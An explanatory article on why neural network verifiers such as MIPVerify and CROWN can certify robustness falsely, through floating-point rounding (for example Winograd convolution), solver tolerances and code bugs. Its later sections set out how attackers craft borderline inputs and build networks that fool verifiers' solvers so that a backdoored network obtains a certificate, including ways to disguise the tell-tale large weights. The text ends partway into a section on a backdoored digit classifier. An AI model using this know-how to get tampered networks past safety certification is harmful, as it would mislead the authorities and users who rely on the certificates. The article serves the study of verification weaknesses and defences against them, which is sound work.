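# How neural network verifiers give wrong guarantees: floating-point error and software bugs

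## What a neural network verifier proves, and how computers round numbers

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a given region. Most often the network classifies images and the property is robustness, which means that no small change to a particular picture changes the label the network gives it. Testing cannot establish this because even a tiny region around one picture contains far more inputs than anyone could run. A verifier instead uses the network's weights to analyze the region as a whole.

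Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but receive a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers proposed many defences and tested them by attacking them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, pointed out that several defences that looked successful on publication later failed against new attacks. A proof would rule out such attacks for the inputs it covers. The same methods apply outside image recognition. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that takes five measurements of a nearby aircraft and outputs one of five advisories to avoid a collision. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe one of the benchmark's properties, that the network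 never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

Researchers have repeatedly found verifiers reporting a property as proved when an input that violates it exists. Some of these false proofs come from the way computers round numbers, and others from bugs in the verifier's code.

### The robustness property

A classifier computes a function f that turns an input x (a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses) into one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Let x* be an input with label y. The network is robust at radius ε around x* if

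for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε and every label i: f_y(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0.

The double bars denote distance. In much of this work, that is the largest change to any single pixel, so the region is a box around x*. The formula follows *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which counts a tie between two labels as safe.

Suppose a network receives the brightnesses of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and labels them "flat" or "edge". It gives "flat" a fixed score of 0.3 and "edge" the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). ReLU(z), which most verified networks apply at every hidden neuron, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The "edge" score therefore equals the difference in brightness between the pixels, and the margin in favour of "flat" is 0.3 − |x₁ − x₂|. At x* = (0.5, 0.5), where the pixels are equally grey, the margin is 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the two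 brightnesses can differ by at most 0.2, so the margin is always at least 0.1 and the network is robust. At ε = 0.2, the input (0.7, 0.3) is a counterexample, because its margin is −0.1 and the network labels it "edge". At ε = 0.15, the smallest margin is exactly zero, so even a tiny numerical error can change the verifier's answer.

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample. According to Tjeng and colleagues, a network is robust exactly when no allowed input gives a wrong label a higher score than the right one, so the verifier looks for such an input. It prints "sat", short for satisfiable, if it finds one, and "unsat" if it can show that none exists. "Unsat" therefore means that the network is robust, which confuses newcomers. The same method can check other properties, because any condition on the inputs can replace the box and any condition on the outputs can replace the one on the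 label.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query, while an incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". A verifier can have either quality without the other. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. A program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "proved" whenever it finds none will never miss a true property, but it is unsound. Some of its proofs will be false, because failing to find a counterexample does not show that none exists.

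In practice, how complete a verifier is depends on how long it can run. Tjeng and colleagues note that with a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries. Soundness, by contrast, is not a matter of degree, and a user has trouble noticing when it fails. Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an "unsat" answer comes with nothing comparable to run. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the verification problem, which is NP-complete even for simple networks. In the worst case, all known methods need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A proof that no counterexample exists can therefore be enormous, and most verifiers do not write one out.

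### How the main kinds of verifier work

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. In the simplest form, interval bound propagation, these limits are plain numbers. For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each hidden neuron outputs something between 0 and 0.2. The "edge" score is then at most 0.4 and the margin at least −0.1. The true minimum margin is 0.1, so the network is robust, but the verifier returns "unknown" because the intervals don't record that the two neurons can never be active together. Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. Let z = x₁ − x₂. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1, and ReLU(−z) is at most −0.5z + 0.1. When the verifier adds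 the two bounds, z cancels and the "edge" score is at most 0.2. The margin is then at least 0.1, which proves the network robust. In larger networks, the gaps between the linear bounds and the true neuron outputs accumulate, so this method often returns "unknown" too.

A second approach hands an exact description of the network to a general-purpose optimizer. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) deals with linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole values. The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear, and Tjeng and colleagues get round it with one extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

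y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, then y = x, and if a = 0, then y = 0. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole region is "stable" and needs no extra variable, which is why these verifiers run bound propagation first. The solver then searches over the remaining 0/1 choices. Tjeng and colleagues ran their tool, MIPVerify, on a classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others. An older family of complete verifiers uses a similar exact encoding with SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution.

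Exact encodings become too slow on large networks, while bound propagation raises false alarms. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents branch and bound as the way to combine the two. The verifier first tries bound propagation on the whole problem. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, either by cutting the input region in two or by taking an unstable neuron and treating "input positive" and "input negative" as separate cases. It then computes bounds for each part and keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. On the two-pixel network, one split is enough even for plain intervals. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the "edge" score is at most 0.2, and the other case is symmetric. Splitting on a neuron does not automatically tighten the bounds elsewhere, because ordinary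 propagation cannot use the new constraint on that neuron's input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how the β-CROWN algorithm includes this constraint through adjustable multipliers, which the verifier optimizes along with the bounds. Much of the method's speed comes from running the many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

This last design now leads the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them as "unsat". Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network at many points and reports "unsat" if the sampled outputs stay within the limits.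 Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### How computers round numbers

So far we have treated f as a function on real numbers, but computers almost always evaluate it in floating-point arithmetic. This works like scientific notation in base two, with each number written as an integer, called the significand, times a power of two. The format sets p, the maximum number of bits in the significand. The last two columns below follow from the parameters of the standard formats, which are given in *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023).

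| Format | Significant bits p | Unit roundoff 2^−p | Smallest positive whole number it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | about 0.0005 | 2,049 |
| float32 | 24 | about 0.00000006 | 16,777,217 |
| float64 | 53 | about 1.1 × 10^−16 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

(Some authors quote 23 and 52 bits for float32 and float64. They leave out the leading bit, which is 1 for all but the very smallest numbers, so that the machine need not store it.)

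The numbers a format can represent are not evenly spaced. The gap between neighbours doubles at every power of two, and in float32 it reaches 2 at 2^24 = 16,777,216. When the exact result of an operation falls into a gap, the machine must round it. The IEEE 754 standard, which has governed floating-point arithmetic since 1985, requires addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to return what one would get by computing the exact result and then rounding it. The default is to round to the nearest representable number and, if two are equally near, to take the one whose significand is even. Barring results too large or too small for the format, this gives a simple guarantee for any single operation ∘:

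computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u is the unit roundoff, 2^−24 for float32. Errors from successive operations compound, though slowly. After m roundings the combined factor differs from 1 by at most mu/(1 − mu), a bound that *TAO* (2025) uses in its analysis of neural networks. For a thousand float32 operations that comes to about 0.00006.

Rounding errors this small hardly matter for most inputs to most networks, but they can matter in sums where large terms cancel. For example, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in float32 gives 0 instead of 1. To add two numbers, the machine aligns them to the larger exponent, adds them, and rounds the result, as *Hawkeye* (2026) sets out step by step. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 would need 25 significant bits. It lies halfway between two representable neighbours, 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the tie rule selects 2^24. This loss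 of the smaller term is called absorption. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. Float64 has enough bits to hold the exact sum, so the result is 1.

If the same three terms are reordered as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, the large terms cancel first, without error, and float32 returns the exact answer, 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ.

This is consistent with the guarantee above, because the single rounding in the first calculation had a relative error of less than 2^−24, as the standard requires. But the error bound for a whole sum grows with the total absolute value of its terms, regardless of what they add up to. The bound is roughly 4 for a sum with two roundings and terms totalling about 2^25 in absolute value, even if the true sum is 1. Absorption can also cause errors in long sums without any cancellation. For example, a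 float32 counter that repeatedly adds 1 stops increasing at 16,777,216. Very large values can also overflow, which *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) lists as another reason why associativity fails. If M is the largest finite number in the format, (M + M) − M gives infinity, while M + (M − M) gives M.

A neural network mostly computes long sums, because each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. Neither the mathematical definition of the network nor ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive it, specifies the order of addition, so the order is determined only when a particular machine runs the network. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how GPU libraries split a sum into blocks and combine the partial results, choosing among many ways to do this based on the chip and the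 dimensions of the problem. The precision can also change without notice. On recent NVIDIA chips, multiplication of float32 matrices typically runs in a coarser format, TF32, which keeps 10 stored significand bits of each input instead of 23, unless the programmer switches this off.

### Three places where a proof can part from reality

**Rounding in the deployed network.** A verifier normally proves a theorem about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network, which runs in a car or a phone, rounds its results and is therefore a different function, so even a flawless proof about the real-arithmetic network can be false of it. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-arithmetic network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. Jia and Rinard's misclassified inputs close to the decision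 boundary are evidence of this kind of failure, as are the networks that Szász and colleagues built to behave differently depending on the hardware or software. Rounding can also make a counterexample over the real numbers disappear. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the competition's organizers checked each submitted counterexample by running it in one fixed version of one software library. If the output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organizers did not use the result to penalize a rival that had answered "unsat". They concede that under any such rule, the decision in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

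**Rounding in the verifier.** The verifier is also a numerical program, so its bounds and its solver's results contain rounding errors. If the true lower limit on a margin is slightly negative but the computed one is slightly positive, the verifier reports a proof of something false even about the real-arithmetic network. A well-known way to protect bound propagation from this is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. MILP solvers generally use ordinary floating point with small tolerances and have no such protection. Zombori and colleagues designed networks that exploit this weakness to make a MILP solver return wrong results.

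**Errors in the verifier's code.** Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, developers must write a new module by hand for nearly every new type of network layer, which they call "tedious, repetitive, and error-prone" work. A wrong sign or a mishandled layer can produce a false answer even without rounding error. One competitor in 2026, Agate, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output. The organizers caught the mistake by running the counterexamples, a check that does not exist for a false "unsat". The main evidence on such false proofs comes from test problems whose designers know the right answer in advance, often because they planted a counterexample.

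Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but Szász and colleagues stress that the proof would still apply only to the real-arithmetic network, unless the deployed network also computed exactly. Exact arithmetic also would not correct a formula that a programmer had typed wrongly.

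## Misclassified inputs close to the decision boundary

A verifier can certify an image that the deployed network then misclassifies, even if nobody has tampered with the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed how to find such images deliberately. In its main attack, first circulated in 2020, the attacker leaves the trained network unchanged and chooses only the inputs. The target is MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on mixed-integer programming. Researchers still describe MIPVerify as "sound and complete", for example in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). That description fits the mathematical method, but the attack tests whether the program's answers hold when the network runs in float32.

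### Every classifier has borderline inputs

The attack depends on pictures that are robust by almost nothing, and Jia and Rinard begin by proving that practically every classifier has some. Fix a label y and let m(x) be the margin at x, meaning the score of y minus the highest other score. Let w(x) be the smallest margin anywhere within distance ε of x, so that the network is robust at x whenever w(x) is positive. Their Proposition 1 concerns a continuous network that is robust at some input with label y but does not give the label y to every input. For such a network and any number E > 0, however small, there is an input x₀ with

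0 < w(x₀) < E.

The proof relies on the continuity of w, the smallest margin in the region around x. Moving x slightly moves the region slightly, and because m is continuous, w also changes only slightly. The value of w is positive at the robust input and negative at an input with a different label, because that input lies in its own region. Therefore, w takes every value in between along the straight line connecting the two inputs, including some between 0 and E.

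In the two-pixel network from the previous section, with ε = 0.1, the allowed changes can widen the difference in brightness by 0.2. For pixels not close to black or white, the smallest margin around (x₁, x₂) is therefore 0.1 − |x₁ − x₂|. The picture (0.5999999, 0.5) is then robust by a margin of 10^−7, and the worst input in its region is (0.6999999, 0.4). Better training can change which pictures are borderline, but the proposition also applies to the improved network.

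In exact arithmetic, the certificates for these pictures are correct because the network is robust around them. A certificate becomes false when the remaining margin is smaller than the deployed network's rounding error.

### The attack on MIPVerify

The attacker starts from a test picture that MIPVerify certifies and dims it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor between 0 and 1. For most pictures, certification fails at some factor in this range. The attacker finds that factor by binary search, using MIPVerify to test the factor midway between one at which the picture is certified and a lower one at which it is not. About 24 halvings narrow the gap between the two factors to 10^−7. The result is a picture that MIPVerify certifies but would not certify if it were dimmed by a further, invisible amount.

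The attacker then uses MIPVerify to find the input with the smallest margin in that picture's region. The attacker asks whether any allowed input has a margin below a small positive number τ, rather than below zero. Once τ is just above the true minimum, the answer changes to "sat" and MIPVerify returns an input with a margin below τ. Jia and Rinard call the certified picture "quasi-safe" and this input "quasi-adversarial".

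The attacker then uses the deployed network to push the worst input across the decision boundary. The attacker adds random noise of at most 2 × 10^−7 to the pixels in one small patch, runs the network, and keeps the change if the computed margin has shrunk. The search goes over the whole picture up to 1,000 times. Neighbouring float32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so one round of noise moves a bright pixel by at most about three representable values. Such small changes hardly affect the exact margin, but they alter how the individual operations round. Gradients, which usually guide adversarial attacks, are of little use here. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, point out that helpful rounding errors do not necessarily lie in the direction of the gradient.

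A misclassified input refutes the certificate only if it lies inside the certified region. Jia and Rinard therefore keep every pixel within ε of its value in the certified picture, whether the difference is computed in float32 or float64.

### Results on five implementations

Jia and Rinard attacked two networks, one that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and one that classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Both had the same small design, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The training method encouraged stable ReLUs, which make exact verification faster. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. Jia and Rinard randomly selected 32 certified images from each dataset.

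They ran each network in PyTorch with five different routines for convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image and takes a weighted sum at every position. All five routines compute the same function on real numbers. This gave 32 × 2 × 5 = 320 cases, and the attack succeeded in 82 of them.

| Convolution routine | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) | Total (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
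| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| CPU, default routine | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 | 32 |

Each of the five routines failed on some images, and all five failed on a few of them. Jia and Rinard's repository *realadv* (2021) contains the code, the attack logs and the misclassified images.

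Many of the attack's 238 failures occurred because exact verification is slow, and the solver ran out of time before the dimming had reached the edge, which left a large margin at the supposedly worst input. In other cases, the verifier and the deployed network disagreed about where the edge was. Before any nudging, the margin computed by the deployed network was as large as 3.7, far more than rounding error could overcome. The attack always succeeded when this starting margin was below 8.3 × 10^−7. There were 35 such cases, and in 18 of them the margin was already negative, so the deployed network misclassified MIPVerify's worst input without any nudging. The other 47 successes started from larger margins, up to 3.2 × 10^−4. The overall success rate of 26% therefore depends on the solver's speed as well as the size of the rounding errors, and a faster verifier would probably have raised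 it.

It is also hard to tell whether the verifier's rounding or the network's caused a given false certificate. MIPVerify relies on a commercial solver, Gurobi, which accepts small violations of its constraints. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the default tolerance is 10^−6 for ordinary constraints and 10^−5 for variables that must be whole numbers. Both are coarser than the 10^−7 to which the attacker tunes the picture. With default settings, the solver's answer this close to the decision boundary is therefore unreliable even for the real-arithmetic network, and some of the 82 certificates may have been false regardless of float32 rounding.

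### Why Winograd convolution fares worst

Winograd convolution accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. Libraries offer it because it needs fewer multiplications. Take a filter with three weights g₀, g₁, g₂ that slides over four inputs d₀ to d₃. Computed directly, the two outputs are d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ and d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂, which takes six multiplications. The Winograd method uses four products:

p₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀

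p₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

p₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

p₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

The outputs are p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and p₂ − p₃ − p₄. The expressions in the weights do not depend on the picture, so the library can compute them once and reuse them. The method saves work, but the products contain extra terms that have to cancel. For example, the term d₂g₀ enters p₁ with a minus sign and p₂ + p₃ with a plus sign. The machine rounds the sums that contain this term before it cancels.

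In an extreme case, the weights are 1, 0, 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 2^25, 0, so the first output should be 1. In float32, 1 − 2^25 rounds to −2^25, p₂ and p₃ are both 2^24, and the output is 0, whereas the direct method returns 1.

Larger blocks save more multiplications but introduce more of this cancellation. Computing eight outputs of a three-weight filter takes 24 multiplications directly, and 10 if the method handles all eight as one block. Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues give these counts in *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (2018). They also prove that the worst-case error bound grows at least exponentially with block size, and they call the transforms "pathologically bad cases" for floating-point accuracy.

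*NOVA* (2025) compares Winograd and direct convolution across ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using blocks of four outputs. In float32, the results differ by a relative error of about 3 × 10^−7. This difference may change the label of a picture whose margin is around 10^−7. It will not change the labels of ordinary pictures, so a programmer who tests the two routines on those will conclude that they are interchangeable.

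### Altered pictures and altered radii

One objection to the attack is that no real camera produces a picture dimmed to seven decimal places. Jin and colleagues similarly object that the false certificates belong to synthetic pictures, and that the misclassified inputs lie outside the certified regions of the test pictures that Jia and Rinard started from. The attack did not refute any certificate for an original test picture.

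Jin and colleagues keep the picture fixed and adjust the radius instead. They move a copy of a test picture in small steps towards the decision boundary until its label changes, then run the verifier on the original picture with exactly the distance moved as the radius. A sound verifier must not certify the original at that radius, because the misclassified copy lies within it. They tried this on a conventionally trained MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, using a mixed-integer verifier that also runs on Gurobi. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 (15.8%) of the 9,671 pictures for which they had found a label change. On a much smaller network, β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078.

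These figures are also subject to rounding error, because Jin and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the square root of a long sum, and compute it in ordinary floating point in their neural network experiments. The true distance may be slightly larger than the computed one. If so, the misclassified input lies just outside the certified region and does not prove the certificate false. Jia and Rinard measure distance as the largest change to any one pixel, which takes only one subtraction per pixel and is much less prone to this problem.

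How much either result matters depends on how people use the verifier. Someone who certifies a fixed set of test images at ε = 0.1 is unlikely to meet a borderline case by chance. But many people search for the largest radius at which an image is robust by calling the verifier repeatedly with different radii, and this search always ends at a borderline case. Anyone who certifies images submitted by strangers is also exposed to Jia and Rinard's attack, since the attacker can choose the image.

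### An attack on an incomplete verifier

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, the linear bound propagation method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), on the borderline pictures. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify had certified. Its bounds are loose, so it stops certifying pictures well before they reach the decision boundary.

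This protection depends on the network, so an attacker who can design the network can remove it. Jia and Rinard built a small network with a 13 × 13 input, a convolutional layer, two layers of 16 neurons and a final neuron u. The network's two scores are u and the constant 10^−7. They chose the biases so that every ReLU before u is active throughout the region around a chosen input x₀, which means the layers before u compute a single linear function there. They then set the bias of u so that the largest value entering its ReLU anywhere in the region is exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, u is therefore 0 throughout the region, and the second label wins by 10^−7.

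CROWN certifies this network. Like many verifiers, it saves time by merging layers whose ReLUs are always active, using the identity

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The deployed network computes the left-hand side, layer by layer, while the verifier computes the right-hand side. The two are equal for real numbers but round differently. Since the function is linear on the region, CROWN's linear bounds are also exact there, apart from rounding, so they lack the looseness that protected CROWN on the MNIST pictures. The attacker starts at the corner of the region where the input to u is largest and runs the same random search, this time for up to 10,000 passes. Under all five implementations, the search found inputs for which rounding error lifted u above 10^−7 and changed the label. More careful merging would not have made the certificate valid, because the rounding error that activates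 u arises in the deployed network.

A score of 10^−7 would look odd to anyone inspecting the network, but it is easy to disguise. Jia and Rinard suggest multiplying both scores by 10^7 and limiting them to between −2 and 2. The scores are then normally 0 and 1, and a rounding error of 2 × 10^−7 in the first changes them to 2 and 1. Several layers can each multiply by 10, instead of one layer multiplying by 10^7.

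### Verifying a slightly larger radius

Even if false certificates occur only at the edge, Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to avoid them, because nothing guarantees that any particular margin is large enough. With such a margin, a user who wants robustness at ε = 0.09999 would ask the verifier to prove it at 0.1.

For ordinary networks, the evidence supports the proposal more than their answer suggests. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, changed only the order of addition in a float64 linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. Points on the decision boundary switched labels. The switches became rarer as they moved the points away in steps of 10^−12, and after 2,400 steps there were none. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier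 that computes in exact arithmetic and relies on a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the radii people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, he searched for an 8-bit image that would refute a test image's certificate and found none.

So adding a margin to the radius would often work, but the user has no way of knowing when. A larger radius protects the certificate only if the scores change enough over the extra distance. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the attack overcame a gap of 3.2 × 10^−4 between the scores. For an extra radius of 0.00001 to cover that, the gap would have to shrink by 32 per unit of distance. Some networks may be that steep, but if two scores differ by 10^−7 everywhere in the input space, a verifier can correctly prove the real-arithmetic network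 robust at any radius, and rounding can still change the label.

Requiring a minimum difference between the scores would catch that network, but not one that multiplies its scores by 10^7 at the end.

Subtracting a constant from a certified radius fails for a related reason. Jin and colleagues report successful attacks within the computed radius minus 0.1. To show how large the errors can get, they use a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10^−9 and inputs of 3.3 × 10^9. The error in its computed radius reaches the order of 1,000, which is small relative to the radius itself, which is above 10^16. Float64 numbers of that size are at least 4 apart, so subtracting 0.1 does not change the stored value. A margin proportional to the radius would handle this example, but it would not be a guarantee, because the rounding error also depends on the weights and the number of operations.

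Murray provides the strongest evidence against a fixed margin. He took the MNIST classifier, added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic the function hardly changes, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at ε = 0.3. In float32 the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so ordinary testing would not reveal the change. Yet for 24 of the certified pictures, Murray found an 8-bit image within ε to which the deployed network gave a different label. His attack used unaltered test pictures and a standard radius, which the earlier attacks did not combine, but it required changing the network's weights.

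A safe margin has to come from a proved bound on the rounding error at every input in the region, because experiments can miss the largest errors. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran their classifier 1,000 times on a GPU, they saw no label switches more than 700 steps from the boundary, but other orders of addition could still cause them more than three times as far away. Murray derives a bound and subtracts it before certifying, and the resulting check rejects every false certificate he had found. Jia and Rinard suggested a MILP solver that rounds conservatively, or a network with values coarse enough for its outputs to be rounded back to the exact result. They warned that conservative rounding must match the way the deployed network calculates, because a switch to Winograd convolution or to a lower-precision chip could invalidate the guarantee.

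## Networks built to make the verifier's solver round wrongly

An attacker who supplies the network as well as the input does not need borderline pictures. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that MIPVerify reports as robust although counterexamples fill half of the region being checked. The error arises in MIPVerify's optimization solver, so these certificates are false even if the network is computed in exact real arithmetic. The researchers expect that authorities will one day certify AI systems before use and may rely on verifiers to do so. A supplier could then obtain a certificate for a network with a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger.

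### A neuron that rounding switches off

The simplest of these networks takes one number x between 0 and 1. It gives one label to inputs up to 0.5 and another to inputs above 0.5, using three neurons in a row:

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)

B = ReLU(1 + σA)

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

The slope σ is a number below −2, and ω is a very large positive number. The first label's score is C and the second's is ReLU(1 − 2C), so the first label has the higher score when C is 1, and the second does when C is 0.

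If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0 and B is 1, so C receives ω − ω + 1, which equals 1. If x is above 0.5, B falls below 1. Multiplying by ω turns that shortfall into a large negative input to C, so C is 0. With σ = −3 and ω = 2^54, the change from 1 to 0 happens over an interval smaller than the gap between neighbouring float64 numbers at 0.5, so C is in practice a step function.

With ω = 2^54, float64 absorbs the 1 when a machine adds it to ω or −ω, so the three ways of grouping the terms do not all give the same result:

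(ω − ω) + 1 = 1

(ω + 1) − ω = 0

(1 − ω) + ω = 0

(With ω = 2^53, the last grouping would still give 1, because float64 can represent 2^53 − 1. The attack needs a slightly larger ω to work in both of the wrong orders.)

The attack assumes that the deployed network adds the constant 1 last, which gives the correct result. Zombori and colleagues point out that the supplier can arrange this, because the verifier examines only the network's structure, not how it runs. If the solver uses either of the other orders, C appears to be 0 for every input, so the second label seems to win everywhere and MIPVerify finds no counterexample.

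The rounding error therefore changes this network's scores from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 for half of all inputs, whereas in Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify, rounding could change the result only for inputs next to the decision boundary. Verifying a slightly larger radius does not help, because the solver makes the same mistake at any radius. Requiring a minimum difference between the scores does not help either, since the solver computes a difference of 1 throughout the region.

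### Why the user cannot choose the order of addition

A user cannot simply tell the solver to add the 1 last, because MIPVerify gives the solver a set of constraints rather than a sequence of operations. The solver then rearranges the constraints in whatever way it estimates will be fastest. In commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX, many of the methods for doing this are trade secrets. Publishing them might not help, because Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition, or any fixed rule for choosing one.

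The error often occurs before the main search begins. MIPVerify first computes limits on each neuron's input to find the stable neurons. It starts with interval arithmetic and moves to slower methods if the limits are too loose. In the procedure Tjeng and colleagues describe, the program stops as soon as it finds an upper limit of zero or less, and replaces the neuron's output with the constant 0. The true upper limit for C is 1, but if the computed limit is 0, the program removes the neuron.

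Zombori's doctoral thesis, *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods* (2025), reports that the simplification removed C in many of the runs. Without C, the remaining problem has no solution, so even a solver with exact arithmetic would report it as infeasible, which MIPVerify takes as proof of robustness. In later experiments, the simplification kept C, and the solver still found no counterexample.

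*Real Numbers are not Real*, part of Gurobi's documentation, suggests how a solver can overlook a valid solution. Gurobi's solver computes in float64 for speed, and its default tolerance for ordinary constraints is 10^−6, however large the numbers in them are. For numbers around 10^10, meeting that tolerance requires a relative accuracy of 10^−16, which float64 cannot deliver, so Gurobi warns that rounding may cause the solver to reject the true optimum as infeasible. The large terms in neuron C are more than a million times larger than 10^10.

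The same manual recommends keeping a model's coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other. The attack uses coefficients that span at least sixteen orders of magnitude. In the manual's example, Gurobi took a linear program that its solver handles easily and multiplied or divided each variable's coefficients by random factors. This is like changing the units, so the problem stays equivalent in exact arithmetic. With factors of up to 10^7, the solver still reached the right optimum but warned that the solution violated some constraints. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost immediately and reported "Infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi attributes this to the fixed tolerances and the scaling, not to a bug.

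In verification, users hope the solver will answer "infeasible", so they have no reason to investigate when it does. In most other applications, people would notice if that answer were wrong. A planner whose solver reports that no timetable exists will look for the cause, especially if last year's timetable still works.

The tolerances also cause errors in the other direction, which are easier to catch. A variable a that must be 0 or 1 can take the value 0.0000099999 and still count as 0. In the constraint y ≤ 10^6·a, this lets y rise to 9.999 when it should be 0. MIPVerify's encoding of a ReLU contains a constraint of this form, y ≤ u·a, where u is the neuron's upper limit. A very loose limit could therefore let a neuron that should be off appear to be on. This slack adds solutions instead of removing them, so it tends to produce false counterexamples, which the user can expose by running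 the network on them.

### Tests with three solvers

Zombori and colleagues drew 500 random slopes between −15 and −2 and combined each with 17 values of ω, the powers of two from 2^54 to 2^70. For each of the 8,500 resulting networks, they used MIPVerify to check whether the input 0.75 had an adversarial example within a distance of 1, which covers the whole input range. One always exists, since 0.25 has a different label. For every network, MIPVerify reported that none existed, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

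Weights above 10^16 would be easy to spot, because training normally produces much smaller ones. The paper shows that an attacker can disguise them by building an equivalent network with no extremely large weight, which a search for large weights would miss. In tests on disguised networks of two sizes, MIPVerify again gave the wrong answer with all three solvers in every case when the disguised ω was above 2^54. At exactly 2^54, it gave the wrong answer with all three solvers for between 92.3% and 98.7% of the networks, depending on the slope and the size of the network. For the others, at least one solver found a counterexample. The paper does not try to make the disguise undetectable, and it predicts an arms race between people who hide such structures and people who look for them.

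### A backdoor in a digit classifier

A network with a single input is only a demonstration, so Zombori and colleagues also built the switch into a real classifier, the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported an adversarial error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1. Adversarial error is the share of test images that are not robust, including those the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged.

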